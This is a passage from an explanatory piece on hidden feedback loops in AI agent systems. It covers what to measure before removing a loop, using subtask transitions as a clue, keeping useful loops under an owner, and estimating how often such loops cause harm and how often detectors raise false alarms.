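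Their scanner's task is also easier, because a missing limit is often visible in the code. The harm from a hidden loop depends on the information that travels around it, so reading the code will often not be enough to judge that harm.

### What to measure before cutting a loop

The builder should compare the system with and without the loop, judging both versions against outside evidence. For the copper briefing, the builder could check the figures against official exchange prices and count the independent sources. Agreement between briefings would be a poor measure because the notes loop can increase it.

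The builder should also measure:

- the loop gain and the delay, to find out whether changes grow, fade or swing back and forth;
- where the output settles, and how far that is from the outside evidence;
- how much of the returning information comes from outside the system;
- how long it takes to stop the loop, including removing everything derived from a bad item.

For the final measurement, the team could save a harmless test note, delete it and see how long its effects last.

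For declared cycles, Gharzeddine and Saab suggest a clue that takes less work to find, which is whether a transition between subtasks ever appears in a successful attempt. In one version of the household test, agents made 69 different transitions, and a builder could consider removing the 10 that never appeared in a success. But in the corresponding financial test, 9 of 12 transitions never appeared in a success, perhaps just because only 17% of attempts succeeded.

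If a hidden loop is useful, the builder can keep it, add it to the diagram and make somebody responsible for it. This addresses much of the concern about undeclared connections and is less of a burden than losing the feedback. A loop that nobody can stop needs more caution. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose prediction models influence each other through the stock market. A bug in one model can change how the other company trades, and neither company controls the whole loop.

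### How often hidden loops do harm

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the hidden loops in deployed agent systems are harmful. We can't estimate it from known incidents, because harmless loops rarely get reported.

An audit of randomly chosen systems, like the one for unlisted channels, could estimate the share of hidden loops that do harm if the auditors also switched off each hidden loop in a copy of the system and checked whether the results improved. If the true rate is about 1 in 50, estimating it to within one percentage point would take roughly 750 loops. Even if auditors found no harmful loops among 150, the true rate could still be 1 in 50.

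The error rates of detectors are also unknown. To measure them, researchers would need test systems whose hidden loops are already known to be harmful or harmless, including loops that take weeks to complete. The harmless loops matter most, because researchers need them to measure how often a detector raises false alarms.
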